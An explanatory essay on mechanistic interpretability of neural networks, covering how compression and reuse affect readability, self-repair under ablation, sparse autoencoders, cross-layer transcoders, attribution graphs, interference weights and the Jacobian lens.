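Other subroutines compute quantities that have no familiar name. One of the transformers that learned modular addition represents each number as a point on a circle, and the point goes round the circle 14 times as the number increases from 0 to 113. Compression might make such quantities more common, if the most compact summary is one people never use, or less common, if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. Reuse gives an inspector more clues, since each context where a subroutine is active narrows down what it could be computing. But it also rules out names that fit only one context, so the right description may be very abstract.

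Reuse is the main reason that a part's role can depend on the task. A part that raises the score of the first person mentioned helps with a question about who spoke first but hurts with one about who spoke last, unless something else corrects it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that even a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. A separate copy for each task would have only one role, so compression causes this problem only to the extent that it leads to reuse.

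Redundancy, which compression reduces, can also make a subroutine hard to inspect. If two parts of a network can each map "Colosseum" to "Rome", ablating one may leave the answer unchanged, and an inspector may conclude that it does nothing. If several tasks relied on one shared part with no backup, ablating it would harm all of them, making that part easier to notice.

Finally, some subroutines have no short description. A subroutine that stores the capitals of 190 countries does something simple, but a complete account of it needs 190 entries. Compression and reuse can shorten that account only if the entries contain redundancy or have something in common.

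One response is to describe how the network was made instead of what it computes. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although training produces millions of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses this approach, which describes a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm. Nobody can state the training data compactly, however, and the survey raises the question of whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even with the data, an inspector could use this description to recreate the network but would have to run it to find out how it treats a new image.

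### Backup parts and counterweights

Backup behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that training produces compact networks. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. This surprised them because the model never loses a layer in normal use, so the robustness looks like a waste of parameters. Backup behaviour also makes it hard to tell which layers are responsible for an answer, since layers that can produce it when the usual layer is missing might count as well.

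In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, running on ordinary training text. Later components compensated in every family, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original effect.

Some of this repair happens without a backup part, through a normalisation step called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by roughly its own size before the transformer scores the possible next tokens. Suppose that a head contributes 2 units towards the right answer, everything else contributes 6, and the vector's size is 10. The score is 8/10, or 0.8. Without the head, the vector might shrink to a size of 8, making the score 6/8, or 0.75. The head accounted for 0.2 of the original score, but removing it lowers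 the score by only 0.05, because dividing by a smaller number makes every other contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda identify this as one mechanism of self-repair. In another, a few neurons that normally lower the score of the likely answer lower it less after the head is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that the opposition between these components is already present in the intact model as a fixed relationship, which challenges the idea that they are responding to damage. Suppose that component A adds 3 to the right answer's score and component B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds, for a net effect of 2. Ablating A lowers the score by 2 instead of 3, because B no longer subtracts 1. This can look like repair, even though the relationship between A and B hasn't changed. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, seven heads fit the paper's rule, and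 all seven counteracted other components, as B does.

A researcher could distinguish a counterweight from a true backup by weakening A gradually. A counterweight should respond in proportion, while a backup should do little until A is nearly gone. Compression that removes redundancy should eliminate spare copies. But a counterweight is not a copy and may serve a purpose in normal use, so even a very compact network could contain many counterweights. They may be common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the total influence against the predicted token was typically seven times the total influence in its favour.

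### Several explanations for one network

The difficulties so far concern particular subroutines. Three theoretical results suggest more general limits on explanation.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that several incompatible circuits or algorithms can fit the same network. With backup parts this is easy to see, since a circuit containing the main part and a circuit containing the backup can each reproduce the answer. But it can also happen in a network with nothing to spare. Consider one that receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has two neurons:

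p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1. It does this by checking whether p − 2q is greater than 0.5, where p and q are neuron activations and q is active only if both inputs are 1. One inspector says that p counts the active inputs, while another says that it only records whether there are any. Both accounts correctly predict the network's answer for all four possible inputs, and they still do when a researcher copies the value of p or q from one input to another.

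The accounts disagree only about the exact score. If the researcher copies p from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the score rises from 1 to 2. According to the second inspector, copying p should have changed nothing, because both inputs contain at least one 1. A more precise measurement therefore resolves the disagreement.

Explanations that fit the same tests may not all fit further tests, so researchers can often eliminate some by trying new inputs and measuring more than the final answer. If two explanations made the same predictions about every input and every intervention, either could be used to predict or control the network. The possibility of competing explanations is more worrying when researchers have tested a published circuit on only one set of prompts, because another circuit might have passed the same tests.

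### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To swap a quantity between two runs, researchers have to decide where in the activations to look for it. They often use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates, then convert the result back. Most studies use linear maps, such as rotations, on the assumption that networks represent information as directions.

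In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without that restriction, and under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for its task, some map matches the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that the network already solves the task, that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

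The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can itself carry out the algorithm. If every input leaves a unique pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from the pattern and look up the value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can supply activations that make the network give the required answer. The swap test then succeeds, although nothing in the network corresponds to the algorithm's intermediate step.

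Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used the name task that Merullo and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, with prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names come in the same order both times and uses the result to choose the answer. With a non-linear map, the swap test succeeded 100% of the time in untrained Pythia language models with random weights. It succeeded less often in two small trained models that had never learned the task.

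The same experiments suggest two replies, one of which is to keep the maps simple. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own, which began to improve at around step 3,000, so the linear map was a much better guide to whether the model had learned anything. However, it sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

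The other reply is to test the map on data it was not trained on. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

A third possibility is to count the map as part of the explanation. A short algorithm that needs an enormous map is then a long explanation, just as a short program saves nothing if its interpreter contains the answers. Researchers proposed something similar in an earlier debate about classifiers trained on activations, but Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never settled. The result casts less doubt on Christensen and colleagues' experiments on coding models, because they edited the stored task by adding and subtracting activations and did not train a powerful map.

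### The cost of searching for circuits

Even if only one explanation fits, researchers may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰. Testing a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Knowing that the circuit is small doesn't always help. There are only 75 million ways to choose five components out of 100, but about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose five neurons out of a million.

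Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method, however clever, can solve these problems quickly for every possible network. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) presented proofs that the problem they studied remains hard even if researchers remove many other obstacles, and that finding an approximate solution is also hard.

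The difficulty depends on the type of network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compared single-layer perceptrons with multilayer networks and found that the same questions about why a model made a decision could be easy to answer for perceptrons but very hard for multilayer networks.

But worst cases need not be typical. Scheduling is intractable in general, yet airlines routinely find good schedules because real scheduling problems have structure that the hardest cases lack. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, and compression could make the search easier if it leads to small circuits with few connections. No one has yet proved this for trained networks.

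Instead of searching for the smallest circuit, researchers can try removing components one at a time and keep each removal that does little harm. This takes only 100 tests for 100 components, but the result may depend on the order of removal and may be much larger than the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for automated methods whose results come with provable guarantees. Methods without guarantees can disagree badly, as the two that Li and Subramani compared did.

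### Compressing a program whose meaning is known

None of these results tests whether compression makes a network harder to read, which would require varying the pressure to compress and seeing what changes. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) did this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so the researchers know what every dimension means without having to interpret the network.

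One of their programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". After "xac", for example, the fraction is one third. The compiled transformer has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the current letter is "x", and one holds the fraction.

Lindner and colleagues then compressed the residual stream. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a single matrix to convert the stream's 14 dimensions into a smaller number and back. The training objective was to match both the original network's final output and the output of each of its layers. The compressed network needed only six dimensions to do the task about as well as the original.

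The researchers examined a version with eight dimensions in detail. The matrix had discarded the dimensions for letters other than "x", which the program doesn't need. The variables most important to the calculation mostly kept their own dimensions. The variables for positions in the string overlapped. One would expect this from superposition, because no two of them are active at the same place. The variable for "this letter is x" also overlapped with the input dimension for "x", which carries almost the same information.

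Compression therefore helped an inspector by leaving fewer irrelevant features to examine, but hindered them because some of the remaining features no longer had separate dimensions. The overlap between the two variables for "x" need not be confusing, since a reader could reasonably treat them as one.

When researchers compressed a compiled program for sorting numbers, the resulting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, even though the researchers had explicitly trained it to preserve them. The compiled program had represented each number's destination as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the third of five places was 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The compressed network seemed to use one dimension whose value gave the place, such as 3, so the researchers' labels were now wrong.

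A network can still be readable when its label is wrong. Many people would find a single number easier to read than a row of zeros and ones, and Lindner and colleagues worked out the new format by inspecting the layers. Their experiment shows that compressing a network into fewer dimensions can make features overlap and can change how the network represents a quantity. It does not show that ordinary training creates the same pressure to compress, because the researchers fixed the number of dimensions and trained only the matrix.

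### Networks with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited connections instead of dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be non-zero.

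The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

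The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which type of mark closes the string.

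Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, so if this explanation is right, the model should overlook the inner list in long text. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They also fooled the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. These successful predictions are much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

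However, the researchers chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They also counted the connections between the main parts of each circuit and the rest of the model, because someone who started without a task in mind would have to sort through all of them.

| Behaviour | Main parts | Their connections | Could someone trace it without data for that task? |
|---|---|---|---|
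| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, including the 9 in the circuit | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Closing nested lists | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably difficult |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense models, and they have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also serve other functions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

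*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* supports the main result at the level of single weights. Only the non-zero weights need explaining, and the paper finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of them in sparse models, but far fewer in dense ones.

To find out whether dense models contain similar circuits, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark into that of a single mark and used the maps to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that at least some readable quantities in sparse models have counterparts in dense ones.

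### Fewer dimensions or fewer connections

Compression affected readability differently in the two experiments. When Lindner and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, features began to overlap. Gao and colleagues instead reduced the number of connections, which made the circuits smaller and easier to follow. The experiments are therefore evidence against any general rule that compression makes a network harder to inspect, or easier.

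Nor does total description length predict the outcome. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of bits needed to record which weights are non-zero is roughly proportional to

L₀ log N

where L₀ is the number of non-zero weights and N is the total number of weights. If L₀ is 10 million, increasing N from one billion to ten billion raises this from about 300 million bits to 330 million. The larger model takes more bits to describe, but it has fewer connections per neuron. Gao and colleagues found that models enlarged in this way were both more capable and easier to interpret. Reducing L₀ while N stays the same shortens the description and also improves interpretability, but it makes the model less capable. What the two changes have in common is fewer connections per neuron, not a shorter description.

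Dense networks match the performance of sparse ones with far less computation, but their circuits are harder to isolate. Developers who choose architectures that make the best use of hardware may therefore get more tangled circuits as a side effect. This supports a narrower version of the argument. The pressure toward tangled circuits comes from the need to save computation and from the network's design, and it need not involve a preference for short programs.

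Neither experiment tests the part of the argument about reuse. The researchers did not vary how many tasks shared a subroutine, and they measured overlap or circuit size, not how well people understood the result. A more direct test would be to train networks on the same tasks with different amounts of sharing, then ask people who had inspected each network to predict what it would do on new inputs.

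## Recovering features and circuits from activations

Gao and colleagues obtained small circuits by training sparse networks from the start. Most networks people want to inspect are dense and already trained, so researchers train a second network to convert the first one's activations into a more readable form. These methods are the main test of the argument's fourth premise, that current tools do not recover shared parts completely.

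### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary has more features than x has dimensions, so it can hold features that are in superposition. The autoencoder works in two steps:

1. The encoder calculates how active each feature is: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c), where training sets the matrix W_enc and the constants b and c. Because of the ReLU, most features can be completely inactive.
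2. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features: x̂ = W_dec z + b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction.

Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second penalises activity, and researchers choose λ to balance the two. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a common alternative in which the encoder keeps only the k largest activations, so the loss needs no penalty.

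Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers label them afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. On the Colosseum prompt, they would hope to find active features such as "English text", "landmark in Rome" and "sentence that states a location".

### Sparsity and description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, lists the active features and their strengths. If L₀ of the D features in the dictionary are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

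L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, because identifying one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits. The table applies this to GPT-2, with 7 bits per number.

| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

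(For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it, but the autoencoder has the shortest code either way.)

The decoder's 25,000 directions must also be stored. At 8 bits per number, they take up about 154 million bits, so the autoencoder begins to save bits overall after about 39,000 tokens. This comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

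The last row shows why sparsity cannot be the only goal. A dictionary with an entry for every text is as sparse as possible, but it is a lookup table. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. At equal reconstruction error, narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary that gave the shortest description contained pen strokes that could be reused in several digits, as the opposite view would predict.

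Ayonrinde and colleagues add that interpretability requires more than a short code, because people must also be able to understand each feature without checking which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to study.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The preference for sparsity can also make an autoencoder divide one feature into several. Suppose that 10% of tokens are about Italy and 10% are about a landmark. A dictionary could have one feature for each property, or it could have three features: "Italy only", "landmark only" and "both". The table applies Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas to these invented numbers.

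| Tokens with both properties | Average active features, two-feature dictionary | Average active features, three-feature dictionary | Bits, two-feature dictionary | Bits, three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter description only when the two properties occur together often enough (in this example, on more than about 2.5% of tokens). An autoencoder trained for sparsity may therefore split features even when this makes the description longer.

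Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, report a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. These Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", then looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. There was none, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. (They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder described below.)

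A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. If a "New York" feature's direction already includes the component that marks a US city, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving "US city" inactive. The general feature then means "US city except New York". A researcher who ablated the general feature might wrongly conclude that the model handles New York by a separate mechanism.

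Both problems can hide reuse. If the model has one mechanism for writing "during", splitting makes it look like several specialised ones. Ameisen and colleagues note that smaller dictionaries may split features less but also capture less of the computation. They expect the solution to be a hierarchy in which general and specific features coexist.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

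### The random-network check

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good interpretability metric should give it a worse score than a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual automated metrics do not do this.

One likely reason is that random layers do not erase the identity of the current word. An autoencoder can still find a feature that is active on "during", and an automated system can label it correctly. A high score shows that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned or uses the feature.

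The result is stronger evidence against automated scores than against autoencoder-based claims in general. Ameisen and colleagues also use such scores, but they test their explanations by changing features and observing what the model does. A random network cannot complete acronyms, for example, so intervening on the network could not confirm an explanation of that ability.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder instead receives an MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output, again using only a few active features. Researchers can study the transcoder's features in place of the layer's neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours transcoders over autoencoders for this purpose.

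In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature receives its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

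ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Training minimises the squared error across all layers plus a penalty on activity.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

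The researchers then replaced all the small model's MLPs with the transcoder and left attention unchanged. The combined network's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors evidently accumulate when each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the one before.

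### Attribution graphs

To explain the model's behaviour on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors. They then build a version of the network that holds these fixed and removes the errors by adding to each transcoder's output whatever it missed. This version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

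An attribution graph shows the steps of this corrected computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the directions the source adds to the residual stream match the direction the target responds to, including any route through the fixed attention patterns. If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so the graph divides each feature's activity exactly among its causes.

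Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When much of a feature's input comes from them, an inspector cannot trace that input back any further. This happened with a request for malware in which random capitals and scrambled letters disguised the words. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so an inspector could not tell from the graph what led to the refusal.

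Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that least influence the output. With their usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers then group features by hand. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. All three matter here only because the word begins with D, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one "supernode". None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

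A graph made in this way is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened groups of features in that model and compared the effects with the graph. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the corrected network and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

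Some individual predictions were also wrong. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if the ones digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The developers estimated that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published examples are therefore a favourable selection, and even those describe only part of the computation. Neuronpedia now hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

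### Matching a subroutine across prompts

Each graph covers only one prompt, so to find a reused subroutine, a researcher has to recognise the same part in several graphs. This worked for the addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the same feature was active in sums and in journal references. Even in this simple task, the researchers sometimes mislabelled features at first. For example, they thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

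Matching is harder when features split, because different graphs may contain different fragments of the same mechanism. Grouping features by hand does not fully solve this, because the right groups depend on the prompt. For example, the three "Digital" features belong together in an acronym task, but not in a task that depends on capitalisation. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post, aims to automate graph interpretation and proposes to test it by transferring features between circuits. Its evidence so far comes from short factual prompts in one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

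Graphs with fixed attention patterns also omit some of the best evidence for reuse. The subroutine that Merullo and colleagues found GPT-2 using for both names and colours consists of attention heads. On the name task, an attribution graph would show that information moved from "Anna" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads selected "Anna". Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs.

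Cross-layer transcoders can also make separate copies look like one shared part. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the network might still contain a separate copy in each layer, in which case ablating one copy would not disable the others. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified graph also hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers.

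The same flexibility can hide an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, another LessWrong post, tested a transcoder on a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that gave the same outputs, and the penalty on activity encouraged this. If the same thing happened when a model was asked which river runs through the city where the Louvre is, a graph might connect "Louvre" directly to "Seine" and omit "Paris". Someone inspecting the graph would then miss a step that other questions could share. The post's evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

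### Interference weights

One can also look for connections that hold on every prompt, instead of comparing graphs. The "virtual weight" between any two transcoder features is the dot product of the direction that the first adds to the residual stream and the direction that the second responds to. A reused subroutine should then appear as a part of the network with connections from features used in many tasks.

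Superposition makes virtual weights harder to interpret because millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, so almost every pair of feature directions overlaps slightly. An overlap of 0.1 between a feature for chess and a feature for Norwegian verbs gives a virtual weight of 0.1, even if the two are never active together. Connections like this, which do nothing useful or make predictions worse, are called interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many had no clear relation to games.

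One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This removed many of the unrelated connections, but it gives almost no weight to an important connection in which one feature always suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together. Restricting the analysis to a single domain works better. Among features that were active on two-digit sums, most of the connections made sense. But an inspector who selects only addition features cannot discover that something outside addition uses them.

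Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful connections were strong in both, while the interference varied independently. They also compared ways of telling useful connections from interference, the most direct of which is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises. This would take far too much computation for a large model, since a dictionary of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs. They describe their results as very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general rather than one prompt at a time.

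*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies this direct approach to a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

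Turner and colleagues ranked connections by their average effect on the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. The model's training loss was about 3.33 nats. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

Keeping only the most beneficial connections might shorten the description. The researchers estimated each connection's benefit in a random sample by removing it and measuring the change in loss. About 2.4% of connections provided 90% of the total benefit, and keeping only that share would leave about 8 million. They caution that removing many connections at once may have effects that these separate measurements miss. Even 8 million is more than twice the number of parameters in the original network, so the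 expanded description would still be longer than the network, although its individual connections might be easier to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a shorter description.

### Putting activations into words

Other methods translate activations directly into language without using a dictionary. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier layer's activations and lists the words with the highest scores. It works less well in early layers, where the network may represent the same information in different directions than the final layer does.

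Researchers can also train a language model to explain another model's activations. This explainer receives the activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "What does the user want?", and learns from examples to answer it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt described one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. An explainer can give whole sentences instead of single words, and it could in principle use any information in the activations. But a correct answer does not show how much of that information it used, because a capable explainer might extract only the general topic and fill in the rest with likely details. One way to check is to change the activations and see whether the explanation correctly predicts how the original model's behaviour changes.

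*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens and tests it extensively in this way, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h would alter the final residual stream at the current and later positions. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary by

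softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that the activation would tend to make the model say in many contexts, whether or not it is about to say them.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the "spider" direction was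 not just representing the answer "8".

### What the Jacobian lens can reach

The "J-space" is the set of activations that one can build from a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. The part of the activations in this space never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. The lens gave almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of the layers.

The small part still has large effects. To show this, the researchers found directions for various concepts without using the lens, split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it, and swapped each part separately.

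| Task | Share of the direction's variance inside the J-space | Successful swaps, inside part | Successful swaps, outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had been told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

A swap counted as successful on the first task if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and on the second task only if the new answer ranked first. Later layers produced some of the outside part's effect by copying the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this copying on the two-step questions, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

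In an experiment relevant to reuse, the researchers also swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. When the swap succeeds, several later computations evidently accept the same representation as input. A common format would make subroutines easier to share, because they would need less routing for each new task. But the experiment does not identify the subroutines that use the format, or show whether tasks share them.

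The method also misses information that the model uses. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens to write are harder to detect. Much of what a model does also seems not to depend on the J-space. According to Anthropic's *global workspace* summary, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers prevented it from using this space.

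In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had been tracking the length while it wrote, but the lens could detect it only when the task required the model to put the length into words or reason about it.

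## Recovering subroutines from the weights

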